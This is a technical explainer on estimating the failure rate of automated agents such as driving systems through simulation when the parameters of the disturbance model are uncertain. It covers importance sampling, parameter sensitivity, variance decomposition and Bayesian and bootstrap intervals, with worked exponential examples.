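# Estimating an agent's failure rate when the parameters of the disturbance model are uncertain

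## What a simulated failure rate assumes

An agent's failure rate is the probability that one episode of its operation ends in failure. The agent may be a driving system, an aircraft controller or any other trained policy (a learned rule that turns observations into actions), and the episode may be a lane change, a flight or an hour in a warehouse. When failures are rare, waiting for them to happen in real operation takes too long. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, give a figure of one fatal crash per 99 million miles driven in the United States, a distance that would take an average licence holder 6,877 years to drive. Engineers therefore use simulation. They write down a probability distribution for everything outside the agent that varies between episodes, such as sensor noise, gusts or the behaviour of other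 drivers, then run the agent against many random draws from it and count the failures.

This distribution is the disturbance model. Its parameters, written θ, are the few numbers that specify it within its family, such as a mean or a standard deviation. Engineers fit them to limited data or guess them, so the simulated failure rate is also uncertain, and running more simulations does not reduce this uncertainty. Structural engineers face the same problem when they compute the chance that a building fails under random loads, as do operations researchers when they simulate queues from limited records. Much of the theory comes from those two fields.

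### The failure rate as an integral

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual set-up. An agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step t, a disturbance x_t enters, such as an error in a range reading, a push from the wind, or another car's sudden braking. The sequence x = (x_1, …, x_T) has a probability density p(x | θ), which comes from expert knowledge or from data. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), for example, the model of ordinary traffic comes from public data that the US Department of Transportation collected. The simulator turns the sequence into a trajectory of states, and a safety property separates the acceptable trajectories from the failures. For two aircraft, a failure might mean being less than 500 feet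 apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

Let F be the set of disturbance sequences that end in failure, and let the indicator 1{x ∈ F} equal 1 for a sequence in that set and 0 for any other. Then

P(θ) = ∫ 1{x ∈ F} p(x | θ) dx.

This is the conditional failure rate, the rate at which the agent would fail if the parameters were exactly θ. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) defines the same integral for structures under load. With many time steps and several disturbances at each, the integral can have hundreds of dimensions. F has no formula, so the analyst has to simulate a sequence to find out whether it belongs to F. The analyst therefore uses Monte Carlo estimation, drawing N sequences from p(x | θ), simulating each and dividing the number of failures by N.

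### The failing sequences stay the same

In that integral, θ appears only in the density, not in F. If a sequence of gusts makes a particular controller fail, it does so whether such gusts come every week or once a century. Changing θ changes the probability of the sequence but not its outcome. A simulation run correctly classified as a failure or non-failure therefore stays correctly classified, whatever the analyst later believes about θ.

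The argument holds only if the agent and the simulator are fixed and all the randomness is in the disturbances. Corso and colleagues explicitly assume the first condition, and in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) the disturbances account for every random element of the simulation. Either condition can fail unnoticed. For example, many simulators produce sensor noise by drawing a standard normal number z and multiplying it by a standard deviation σ. If the analyst treats z as the disturbance, the same z may be harmless at σ = 1 but cause a failure at σ = 2, so the failure set changes with σ. Treating σz, the error that reaches the agent, as the disturbance avoids this problem.

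An agent's design can also depend on θ. For example, if engineers tune a position filter to the assumed noise level, retuning it for every θ they try gives a different filter each time. Other uncertain quantities, such as tyre friction, are part of the simulator's physics. In either case, the failure set can change with θ. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) handles uncertain model parameters by adding them to the random inputs. The failure set is then fixed in this larger input space.

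Some randomness can remain outside the disturbances. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) allows the agent to choose its actions at random, and the environment to respond at random, even after the disturbance is given. The complete trajectory, including its states and actions, must then be held fixed as θ varies. Whether the trajectory counts as a failure does not depend on θ, and θ affects its probability only through the disturbance terms. When Delecki and colleagues divide a trajectory's probability under one disturbance model by its probability under another, all the other terms cancel. This works even if the disturbances depend on the current state, as when drivers brake harder in dense traffic.

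### The exponential example

A case small enough to check by hand has one disturbance per episode. Call it X, and think of it as the severity with which another car cuts in. X follows an exponential distribution with unknown mean θ, so the probability that X exceeds any value x is exp(−x/θ). The agent copes with every X up to a fixed threshold b and fails above it. The failure set is X > b, wherever θ lies, and

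P(θ) = exp(−b/θ).

A log holds n independent values of X. Their average, m, is also the value of θ that makes the logged data most probable. Suppose the threshold b is 13.8 times the average severity m. Substituting m for θ gives exp(−13.8), or about one failure in a million episodes. This is the plug-in estimate, which evaluates P at the single best-fitting parameter value as if that value were certain.

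The example simplifies what engineers do in practice. Zhao and colleagues took 173,692 recorded lane changes in which the gap between the two cars was closing, and measured the danger of each by the inverse of the time to collision. They modelled this quantity with an exponential distribution, fitting its mean separately at different speeds. Their simulation also sampled the speed of the car ahead and the distance to it, so their failure set was not a threshold on one variable.

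A formula gives the answer here, but for a real agent the analyst has to estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate by simulation. Beck and Zuev show that plain Monte Carlo needs about 1/(pδ²) runs to estimate a small probability p with relative error δ, which for one in a million and a 10% error means 100 million runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The analyst draws disturbances from a different density q, chosen to make failures common, and counts each failure not as 1 but as the likelihood ratio p(x | θ)/q(x), the disturbance's density under the original model divided by its density under q. If q produces some failing disturbance a thousand times too often, each occurrence counts for a thousandth, and the weighted average still converges on P(θ), provided q can produce every failing sequence that the original model can. In the exponential example, drawing X with mean b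 instead of m makes 37% of the runs fail. A value just past the threshold has a weight of about 0.00004, and roughly 1,850 runs achieve the same 10% error. Zhao and colleagues report a 2,000- to 20,000-fold reduction in simulation for their lane changes. A badly chosen q can do worse than plain Monte Carlo, and this risk grows with the number of time steps. Even a perfect q only makes it faster to estimate P(θ) at the θ the analyst supplied.

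### Variability in the world and lack of knowledge

The exponential example involves two kinds of uncertainty. Cut-ins vary in severity, and they would still vary if the analyst knew θ exactly. Engineers call this variability aleatory. The analyst's uncertainty about the mean is epistemic, because the mean has a definite value that a longer log would narrow down. Li and colleagues draw the same distinction for wind loads on a building. The wind is random, while its statistical description is based on historical records and improves as the records grow.

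Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory depends partly on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a better model could reduce it, and as aleatory if not. Suppose the standard deviation of sensor noise differs from one car to the next. An engineer certifying a single car can treat that standard deviation as an unknown constant and estimate it by testing the car. If the engineer wants the failure rate of a whole fleet, the variation across cars belongs in the disturbance model. The analyst has to make this choice before any calculation, because it determines whether the failure rate refers to one car or to the fleet.

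P(θ) already contains the aleatory part. It is a probability because episodes differ. What it leaves out is how far anyone knows θ.

### Three errors in the estimate

Simulation error comes from running finitely many episodes. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of episodes, and it is easy to estimate. Beck and Zuev start from a uniform prior and obtain a beta distribution for the failure probability after k failures in N simulated runs. The mean of that distribution is (k + 1)/(N + 2), so a thousand runs without a failure give a mean of 1 in 1,002. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the same formula for independent trials to account for epistemic uncertainty about a failure probability. That description can mislead when the trials are simulated. Trials on real roads give a beta distribution for the real failure probability on those roads, but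 simulated trials give one for P(θ) at the single θ the analyst chose. With enough runs, that distribution will narrow around P(θ) even if θ is wrong.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about θ itself, and only more information about the world reduces it. In *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020) prescribe more computation for simulation error and more real-world data for what they call input uncertainty. They warn that input uncertainty can overwhelm simulation error, and that ignoring it may lead to unfounded confidence. An analyst who has spent months on an importance sampler may therefore be reducing the smaller of the two errors. The paper also applies the word "aleatory" to simulation error, but in the sense given above it refers to the variability of the world, which more computation can't remove.

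The remaining error is a wrong model. The disturbance distribution may belong to a different family from the one assumed, or the simulator may misrepresent the agent or its surroundings. Zhao and colleagues chose an exponential distribution for inverse times to collision for simplicity, although a Pareto distribution, whose tail falls off more slowly, fitted about as well, with a difference of 0.23% in their criterion for comparing fits. Such a choice can greatly change the estimated probability of rare disturbances. In the exponential example, switching to a generalised Pareto distribution with the same mean m and a mild shape parameter of 0.1 raises the probability of exceeding 3m from 5.0% to 5.6%, a change that would be hard to detect in a modest log. It raises the probability of exceeding 13.8m from 1 in a million to about 92 in a million.

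The log has the least data in the range where failures occur. In a log of a hundred exponential values, the largest is on average only 5.2 times the mean, so all of the model's predictions near b are extrapolation. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) object to fitting one simple distribution to all of the lane-change data, because normal driving dominates the fit and the errors in the tail can be large. They fit separate pieces to separate ranges instead, which helps only where the tail contains some data.

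How much a missing tail matters depends on how the failure happens. In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) studied the probability that a sum of many independent disturbances exceeds a high level, and cut off the tail of each disturbance to imitate limited data. With light tails, the sum grows large because every term is a little above average, so the probability depends mostly on the well-observed middle of the distribution and the cut changes it little. With heavy tails, one enormous term usually causes the failure, and cutting it out removes nearly all of the probability. This suggests checking whether an agent fails after a long run of moderately bad disturbances or after a single extreme one. The exponential example has a light tail, but its failures come from one extreme value, so the tail matters a lot.

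Statistical methods for uncertain parameters, whether they average over θ or try many values of it, do not account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude errors of abstraction in the simulator and assume that the distribution families are known. Probability boxes, which place a lower and an upper bound on a cumulative distribution function, are a partial exception because some of them do not require a named distribution family, but they do not account for errors in the simulator.

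### What to report

In the exponential example, the family and the threshold are correct by assumption and a formula replaces the simulation, so only the mean is uncertain. The agent fails 3.6 times in a million episodes if the true mean is 10% above m, and 0.22 times if it is 10% below. The plug-in estimate is one in a million in both cases. It would be the same whether the log held 20 values or 20,000, although the larger log supports it far better.

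Li and colleagues hold that with incomplete data a failure probability cannot be a single number and needs a Bayesian description or a set of possible values. The analyst could report the predictive failure rate, which is the average of P(θ) over the values of θ that the data leave plausible, or the spread of P(θ) across those values, or a pair of bounds. These answers can differ widely for the same log, so a regulator applying a fixed limit may pass the agent on one and reject it on another. The analyst therefore has to decide what to report in place of one in a million, and how the answer should depend on n.

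## Checking how much the parameter uncertainty matters

Before working out any of these answers, the analyst can check whether the choice between them matters. The plug-in estimate is good enough for most purposes if plausible errors in θ change the failure rate by 5%, but not if they change it tenfold. The check uses only the log and the failures already simulated, so it needs no new runs.

### Splitting the variance

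Imagine repeating the whole exercise many times, each time collecting a fresh log of the same length, fitting θ to it and running a fresh batch of simulations. Write θ̂ for the fitted value and P̂ for the simulated rate. The variance of P̂ over these repetitions is the sum of two terms:

Var(P̂) = Var[P(θ̂)] + E[Var(P̂ | θ̂)].

The first term comes from parameter uncertainty, since each log gives a different θ̂. The second is the simulation variance, averaged over the logs. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, use this decomposition to explain the problem with modelling the traffic and evaluating the car as separate tasks. The evaluators treat the fitted parameters as exact, so their confidence interval reflects only the second term. The formula has the same form if a posterior distribution for θ replaces the imagined logs.

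### A gradient from failures already simulated

Any simulation supplies an estimate of the second term. For the first, the analyst can treat P as roughly linear in θ near the fitted value, which gives

Var[P(θ̂)] ≈ gᵀ Σ g,

where g is the vector of derivatives ∂P/∂θ_i and Σ is the covariance matrix of the fitted parameters. With one parameter, the standard error of the rate is just the slope of P times the standard error of the parameter. For a maximum-likelihood fit to n events, Σ is approximately the inverse of the Fisher information divided by n. The Fisher information measures how sharply the log-likelihood peaks, and most fitting software can report it.

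The analyst could estimate g by simulating again at a slightly different θ, but the result would be a small difference between two noisy numbers. The score function gives a better route. In the integral for P(θ), only the density depends on θ, and the derivative of a density p equals p times the derivative of ln p. Therefore

∂P/∂θ_i = E[1{x ∈ F} s_i(x)], with s_i(x) = ∂ ln p(x | θ)/∂θ_i.

The quantity s_i, called the score, is positive for disturbances that become more probable as θ_i rises and negative for those that become less probable. Dividing both sides by P gives ∂ ln P/∂θ_i as the average of s_i over the failing sequences. The analyst estimates this by averaging the scores of the failures from the original simulation. If those failures came from importance sampling, the average uses the same likelihood-ratio weights as the estimate of P. If the disturbances in a sequence are independent,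 the sequence's score is the sum of the scores at each time step.

*Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) notes that the method works only if the failure set stays fixed as θ changes, and that the difficulties of estimating a rare probability carry over to its gradient. Failures sampled to estimate P are not quite ideal for estimating g, but the loss is modest. In the test cases of *Optimal Importance Sampling Densities for Estimating Several Expectations at Once* (2026), reusing them required between a fifth and three fifths more model runs than the best sampling density. Sampling for the gradient alone was much worse, because it gave the estimate of P an infinite variance.

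The gradient can miss a kind of failure that is almost impossible at the fitted value θ̂ but common at another plausible value of θ, and no amount of sampling at θ̂ fully fixes this. The simulation will probably contain no examples of that failure, and the average score then will not reflect it.

### The multiplier in the exponential example

For an exponential disturbance with mean θ, ln p is −ln θ − x/θ, so the score is (x − θ)/θ². The threshold b is 13.8 times the fitted mean m. An exponential variable that passes b exceeds it by m on average, so the failing disturbances average 14.8m and their average score is 13.8/m. A 1% error in the mean therefore produces an error of about 13.8% in the failure rate. The multiplier equals ln(1/P) because P = exp(−b/m) at the fitted mean.

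Ten failures from plain Monte Carlo are enough to estimate the multiplier to within about 2%, because the scores of individual failures, multiplied by m, have a mean of 13.8 and a standard deviation of 1.

The fitted mean of n logged events has a relative standard error of 1/√n, which is 10% for 100 events. The formula then gives the failure rate a standard error of 138%, which is too large for a linear formula to work. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, would run from −1.7 to 3.7 failures per million, and a failure rate can't be negative.

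Working with ln P avoids this. Its derivatives are the average scores, and its standard error here is 1.38. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 1.38 and converting back gives an interval from one fifteenth of the plug-in estimate to fifteen times it, or 0.07 to 15 per million. The exact interval, which we can calculate because the sum of exponential variables has a known distribution, is 0.06 to 13 per million. The log-scale check is close enough for its purpose, but it would be less accurate with very few recorded events. When Huang, Arief and colleagues used the Fisher information to build nominal 95% intervals for an exponential mean, the intervals contained the true mean 94 to 95% of the time with 100 events, but only 88 to 90% with 10.

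To bring the standard error of the rate down to 10%, the analyst needs 13.8/√n = 0.1, which means about 19,000 events. Rarer failures make the problem worse:

| Failure rate | Multiplier | Standard error with 100 events | Events needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 6.9 | 69% | 4,800 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 138% | 19,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 207% | 43,000 |

The required log length grows with the square of ln(1/P), much more slowly than the number of plain Monte Carlo runs, but importance sampling cannot reduce it. All these figures assume that the disturbance is exponentially distributed out to the threshold.

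### Intervals that ignore the parameters

Huang, Arief and colleagues tested the effect of parameter uncertainty using a problem with a known answer, the probability that a standard Gaussian disturbance exceeds 5, which is about 0.29 in a million. They drew a log of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 values, fitted the mean and standard deviation, and estimated the probability from 10,000 importance-sampling draws. They repeated this 10,000 times for each log size.

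Each time, they built two nominal 95% intervals. One accounted only for simulation error. The other came from a bootstrap. They generated 1,000 alternative values of the fitted parameters that other logs might have produced, then recomputed the probability for each by reweighting the existing draws. The table gives the share of intervals that contained the true probability. Its last two columns are for the first-order approximation, applied to the same problem directly and on the log scale.

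| Logged values | Coverage, simulation error only | Coverage, parameters included | Average width, parameters included (per million) | Width from linear formula | Width from log-scale formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% | 13.3 | 2.1 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Even with 10,000 logged values, an interval that ignored the parameter uncertainty missed the true failure probability four times out of five and was about an eighth as wide as it should have been. With 100 values, the width of the interval with the right coverage was 46 times the failure probability, so an analyst who does the calculation correctly learns mainly that the log is too short.

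The quick check would have shown all of this without a bootstrap. The linear formula is accurate at 10,000 values, where it gives a standard error of 19%, but falls well short at 1,000, where it gives 60%. The log-scale version stays within about 10% of the bootstrap width throughout. It is reasonable to use the linear formula when it gives a standard error below about 20% and the log-scale version otherwise.

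They then studied the lane-change problem of Zhao and colleagues, with the front car travelling at about 30 metres per second. They fitted exponential distributions to the inverse distance between the cars and the inverse time to collision from 12,304 recorded lane changes, then simulated 100,000 lane changes. Including parameter uncertainty raised the upper confidence limit on the crash rate to roughly 1.5 times the limit from simulation error alone. As they added simulated lane changes, the interval based on simulation error alone kept shrinking, while the interval that included parameter uncertainty settled at a constant width.

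These are early results, from one textbook problem and one driving scenario, and the method assumes that the chosen family contains the true distribution. The more recent *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different kind of parameter, using an emergency-braking controller in the driving simulator CARLA. The parameters are the probabilities that a neural network detects an obstacle at various distances, estimated from simulated images in distance bins. Models that treated the estimated detection rates as exact never gave a range containing the true safety probability. The paper's own method, which puts confidence intervals on the rates, gave ranges that contained the confidence interval for the true value at every bin width tried. Intervals from logistic regression failed when the bins were narrow, so an analyst can include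 some parameter uncertainty and still not include enough.

A bootstrap can also fail if it resamples the data without a model for the tail, because resampling a log can't produce a value larger than any in it. In their later work on sums of disturbances, Huang and colleagues found that with heavy tails this bootstrap vastly understated the uncertainty, even when the number of data points approached the inverse of the target probability. Fitting a separate tail distribution helped somewhat but could introduce bias. Their estimates of how heavy the tail was did identify the problems where the bootstrap was likely to fail, and computing such an estimate requires only the log.

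### Ranking the parameters

A disturbance model usually has several parameters, and the same quantities can be used to rank them by how much their uncertainty matters. If their estimation errors are independent, the variance of ln P is a sum with one term per parameter. To get each term, multiply the parameter's average score by its standard error and square the result. The parameters can then be ranked by their terms' shares of the total.

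In the Gaussian problem, the standard deviation accounts for 93% of the variance and the mean for 7%, even though the standard deviation's standard error, estimated from the same log, is smaller by a factor of √2. This is because the failure rate far out in the tail is more sensitive to a small change in the standard deviation than to a small change in the mean. Ranking the parameters by their standard errors would therefore put them in the wrong order. If the errors are correlated, as they often are when several parameters come from one fit, the variance also contains cross terms. It is then safer to rank groups of parameters than to divide the cross terms among individual parameters.

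Some parameters have no standard error because there are no data to estimate them from. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) estimates some parameters of its accident model from naturalistic driving data and varies the rest across plausible ranges. Half the width of such a range can replace the standard error in a first ranking of the parameters, but the ranking then depends partly on the analyst's guesses.

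The gradient describes only small changes around the fitted value. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) instead modifies an input's density and computes the effect on the failure probability from the simulations already run. A fuller method, from Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, in *A framework for global reliability sensitivity analysis in the presence of multi-uncertainty*, covers the whole range of plausible parameters using Sobol' indices. The first-order index of θ_i is

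S_i = Var(E[log P(θ) | θ_i]) / Var(log P(θ)).

S_i is the fraction of the variance of log P that learning θ_i alone would remove, on average. The total-effect index also counts the variance that θ_i produces in combination with other parameters. Ehre and colleagues take the logarithm so that the ranking reflects changes in the rate's order of magnitude, and because log P is smoother and therefore easier to approximate. If log P is close to linear in the parameters and their errors are independent, S_i equals the share from the gradient, and the gradient-based ranking, which takes less computation, is enough.

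The full calculation is slow because each evaluation of log P(θ) requires estimating the probability of a rare event. Ehre and colleagues therefore fit one fast approximation to the simulator's output and another to log P. *Scarce data-oriented parameter global sensitivity and reliability analysis with multidimensional dependence* (2025) similarly reduces computation by combining one group of importance samples with an approximation of the model, and uses its sensitivity index to choose which variables need more data. Methods are less developed for cases where the analyst has only intervals for the parameters. According to Li and colleagues, gradients at the ends of the resulting range of failure rates give only local information, and a fully satisfactory sensitivity analysis for such ranges remains a challenge.

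### Indices for disturbances answer another question

Much of the recent literature ranks the disturbances themselves. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) defines the index of a disturbance X_i as the share of the variance of the failure indicator that X_i explains. These shares are hard to interpret when disturbances are correlated, so the paper uses Shapley effects, which come from game theory and average the contribution of X_i over every order in which the disturbances could be added. It computes them from a single set of failing samples, for models with more than ten inputs.

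Such an index helps explain why the agent fails, but it does not show which parameter the analyst should learn more about. In the exponential example, the only disturbance explains all the variation between failing and safe episodes, so its index is 1 whether the log holds 20 events or 20,000.

With two disturbances, the disturbance and parameter rankings can disagree. Suppose the agent fails 0.9 times in a million because of severe cut-ins and 0.1 times in a million because of severe gusts. Both severities are exponentially distributed, each with its own failure threshold, and the log contains 20,000 cut-ins but only 100 gusts. The disturbance indices are about 0.9 for cut-ins and 0.1 for gusts. For the parameters, the cut-in multiplier is 13.9 and the standard error of the mean severity is 0.7%, which contributes an error of 0.09 per million to the total failure rate. The gust multiplier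 is 16.1 and the standard error is 10%, which contributes 0.16 per million. By the linear formula, gusts therefore account for 77% of the parameter variance, which probably understates their share because their error is so large. An engineer should therefore work on cut-ins to improve the agent, but record more gusts to improve the estimate of its failure rate.

### More logs or more simulation

The variance decomposition shows whether more simulation runs or more logged events would reduce the error more. In the exponential example with 100 logged events, the importance sampler needed 1,850 runs for a 10% simulation error. The parameter error is 138%, so the combined error, the square root of the sum of squares, is 138.4%. A hundred times as many runs would reduce the simulation error to 1% but the combined error only to 138.0%, while four times as many logged events would roughly halve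 the combined error.

If the analyst has one budget for both, the best division follows from the two variances and the prices. Let the relative variance be A/n from n logged events and B/N from N simulated episodes. For a fixed total cost, this sum is smallest when

spending on logs / spending on simulation = √(A c_log / (B c_sim)),

where c_log and c_sim are the costs of one event and one run. In the example, A is 13.8², or about 190, and B is 18.5 with the importance sampler. If an event costs a hundred times as much as a run, 97% of the budget should go to logging. With plain Monte Carlo, B is a million and logging should get only 12%. A better sampler thus shifts the best use of money away from simulation and towards data.

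Operations researchers have studied this trade-off mostly for choosing the best of several simulated designs. *Data-driven Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (2017) cites earlier work that balanced the two efforts for a single design. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) spends the budget in batches, and after each batch it refits the input models and decides what to buy next. This also makes sense here, because A depends on a failure rate that the analyst does not yet know. *Ranking and Selection with Simultaneous Input Data Collection* (2025) keeps the budgets separate, on the grounds that real-world data usually cost far more than simulation runs. It plans the data collection as if there were no simulation error.

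Reducing the variance is worthwhile only if it could change what someone does. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) ranks uncertain inputs by the value of learning them. Its simplest case is a choice between accepting a system and replacing it with one that practically never fails. Accepting is cheaper when the failure probability is below the replacement cost divided by the cost of a failure. In one example, a failure costs 100 million and a replacement 1 million, so the limit is 1%, and the estimated failure probability is 0.74%. Learning an input is then worth something only if it might raise the estimate above 1%, however much that input contributes to the variance.

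Straub and colleagues apply this to inputs such as the strength of a component, which an engineer can measure once. Nobody can measure next year's cut-ins in advance, so for an agent the same reasoning applies to θ. Suppose the regulator's limit in the exponential example is 100 failures per million. The plug-in estimate from 100 events, one per million, is 3.3 standard errors below that limit on the log scale, so more logging is unlikely to change the conclusion that the agent meets it. If the limit is 3 per million, the estimate is only 0.8 standard errors below it, and 100 events are too few to tell whether the agent meets the limit. About 630 events would widen the gap to two standard errors if the estimate stayed the same. That is a thirtieth of the number needed to estimate the rate to within 10%.

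## Describing what is not known about the parameters

The quick check needs only a standard error for each parameter. If it shows that the parameters matter, the analyst needs to describe more fully which values of θ the evidence supports, and how strongly. The choice of method can change the answer a lot. With a log of 20 events in the exponential example, the upper end of a 95% interval for the failure rate ranges from 68 to 218 in a million across standard methods.

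### From a log to a posterior

Bayes' theorem gives the most complete description. The analyst starts with a prior density p(θ), which expresses what was known before the log D arrived, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability density of the logged data for each value of θ:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ).

Rescaled so that it integrates to 1, the product is the posterior.

In the exponential example, the algebra is simpler with the rate parameter λ = 1/θ, which is different from the failure rate, exp(−bλ). The likelihood of n events with average m is λⁿ exp(−nmλ). Suppose the prior is proportional to 1/θ, which becomes 1/λ when written as a density for λ. The posterior is then proportional to λⁿ⁻¹ exp(−nmλ), which is a gamma distribution with shape n, mean 1/m and relative standard deviation 1/√n.

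The failure rate falls steadily as λ rises, so percentiles of λ convert directly into percentiles of the failure rate. With 100 events, the central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.06 to 13 failures per million, the same as the exact confidence interval for that log. The two intervals agree for every n with this prior and model.

Most disturbance models have no such formula, so the analyst draws samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of θ in proportion to its posterior probability. This takes little computation if the log records the disturbances themselves, because each step only evaluates p(D | θ). It takes much more if the analyst sees only the system's output and has to infer θ through the simulator. *Bayesian Uncertainty Integration for Model Calibration, Validation, and Prediction* (Mullins and Mahadevan) puts the usual requirement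 at 10,000 to 100,000 model evaluations, and therefore replaces the simulator with a fast approximation.

### How much the prior matters

The prior proportional to 1/θ is the Jeffreys prior for an exponential distribution. *The effect of prior probabilities on quantification and propagation of imprecise probabilities* (Zhang and Shields, 2017) defines the Jeffreys prior as proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information. It gives the same answer whether the analyst works with the mean or the rate λ. With a flat prior, the answer depends on that choice, because the posterior of λ has shape n − 1 if the prior is flat over the mean and n + 1 if it is flat over λ. An analyst could defend any of these three priors, and the table gives the resulting failure rates per million.

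| Prior | Median, 20 events | 95% interval, 20 events | Median, 1,000 events | 95% interval, 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/θ | 1.3 | 0.0013 to 218 | 1.02 | 0.43 to 2.4 |
| Flat over the mean | 2.5 | 0.0030 to 373 | 1.03 | 0.43 to 2.4 |
| Flat over λ | 0.64 | 0.0006 to 127 | 1.01 | 0.42 to 2.3 |

Changing the shape parameter by one multiplies the median by about exp(13.8/n), where n is the number of events. This is a factor of 2 with 20 events and 1.014 with 1,000. Even with 20 events, the choice among these priors matters less than how short the log is, because each interval spans about five orders of magnitude.

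Priors built from older data can do more damage. A gamma prior for λ with shape *a* and mean 1/m₀ has the same effect as adding *a* events with average m₀ to the log. Suppose the analyst builds the prior from 1,000 events in another region, where cut-ins are 10% milder, and adds 100 local events whose average m equals the true mean. The 95% interval for the failure rate is then 0.10 to 0.62 per million, which excludes the true rate of 1 per million. The 100 local events alone would give a much wider interval that contains the true rate.

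Zhang and Shields found a more persistent error of this kind. They generated artificial yield strengths for a ship's steel plate from a known distribution, and built priors from old tests of similar steels. One prior came from 58 tests of an older structural steel that was on average 10% stronger. After 10,000 new data points, the analysis using this prior gave 95% probability that the plate's failure probability lay between 7.2% and 8.0%, but the true value was 9.0%. The 58 tests should have had much less influence. In the exponential example, adding 58 events with an average 10% too high to 10,000 correct ones changes the failure rate by less than 1%. The error likely arose because Zhang and Shields stored the prior as a smoothed density built from a finite set of samples. Such a density is practically zero away from the samples, and where a prior is zero, the updated probability stays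 zero however much data is added. An analyst who reuses old data should therefore give the prior wide tails.

### The bootstrap and the normal approximation

The bootstrap and the normal approximation are common methods that need no prior. The bootstrap repeatedly draws n events and refits θ each time. The plain version draws them from the log with replacement, while the parametric version draws new events from the fitted distribution. The normal approximation instead treats the fitted parameters as normally distributed, with the covariance matrix from the quick check.

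Huang, Arief and colleagues tested the normal approximation and both bootstraps on exponential data. The table shows the coverage of the nominal 95% intervals. The last row gives ranges because they calculated the normal approximation in two ways.

| Method | 10 events | 20 events | 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bootstrap | 84.7% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| Parametric bootstrap | 92.2% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
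| Normal approximation | 88–90% | 92–93% | 94–95% |

The plain bootstrap does worst with 10 events because so few values represent the distribution poorly. With 20 events, the coverage of all three methods looks acceptable, but coverage doesn't distinguish intervals that are too low from those that are too high. The parametric bootstrap interval lies entirely below the true mean in 5.7% of logs, instead of the intended 2.5%, and entirely above it in only 0.7%. Underestimating the mean severity makes the agent look safer than it is. For a log with average m, the upper limit on the failure rate is 91 per million with the parametric bootstrap and 68 with the normal approximation, while the exact limit is 218. With 1,000 events, all three limits are close to 2.3 per million.

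The normal approximation also fails when the likelihood is lopsided or has several peaks, and when a parameter is close to a boundary, since it may then give probability to a negative standard deviation. Applying the approximation to the logarithm of the mean raises the limit at 20 events from 68 to 136, which is still too low.

### Expert judgement and bare ranges

No logged data exist for some parameters, so the analyst has to ask people who know the traffic or the sensor. Expert knowledge elicitation is the usual name for turning their answers into a distribution, and *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) reviews how it goes wrong. In some studies, as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. One cause may be that people do not distinguish between high levels of confidence. In a small exercise, participants gave an upper limit for a taxi journey to Heathrow, and their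 first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether they were asked for 95% confidence or for near certainty.

This kind of overconfidence has a large effect on the estimate of a rare failure rate. Suppose an expert gives 0.8m to 1.25m as a 95% interval for the mean severity. If we accept the 95% figure and treat the logarithm of the mean as normal, the interval is as informative as about 77 logged events. If such intervals contain the true value only 65% of the time, it is as informative as about 18.

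Formal protocols are designed to correct for this. In one, the organiser tests each expert on questions with known answers, then gives more weight to those who did well. For a driving agent, the questions could be about average severities at sites with long logs. In another, the experts discuss the evidence and agree on a distribution. This lets them share what they know, but dominant personalities and groupthink can influence the result.

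Sometimes the analyst can defend only a range for a parameter, such as the limits on a sensor's data sheet. The analyst can use the range without assuming a distribution inside it, either as an interval or as part of a probability box. If the mean severity lies between m/2 and 2m, the failure rate lies between one in a trillion and one in a thousand. That interval is too wide to certify anything, but it accurately reflects how weakly the range constrains the rate of failures so far out in the tail.

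### Correlated time steps

All these methods depend on n, and a recording of someone driving contains far fewer independent observations than time steps. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, fitted that model, a standard formula for how a driver follows the car ahead, to trajectories filmed from above a motorway. The model's errors in acceleration were strongly correlated from one moment to the next, and driving actions from about the past five seconds helped to model the current one. Treating these errors as independent, as most earlier fits did, biases the parameter estimates and makes them look too certain.

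Correlation between steps can greatly reduce n. If neighbouring steps have correlation ρ, and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, N steps carry as much information about a mean as N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent values. At ten steps per second and a correlation time of five seconds, ρ is 0.98, so 10,000 steps carry only as much information as about 100 independent values. In the exponential example, an analyst who treated all 10,000 steps as independent would report a standard error of 14% for the failure rate instead of the correct 138%.

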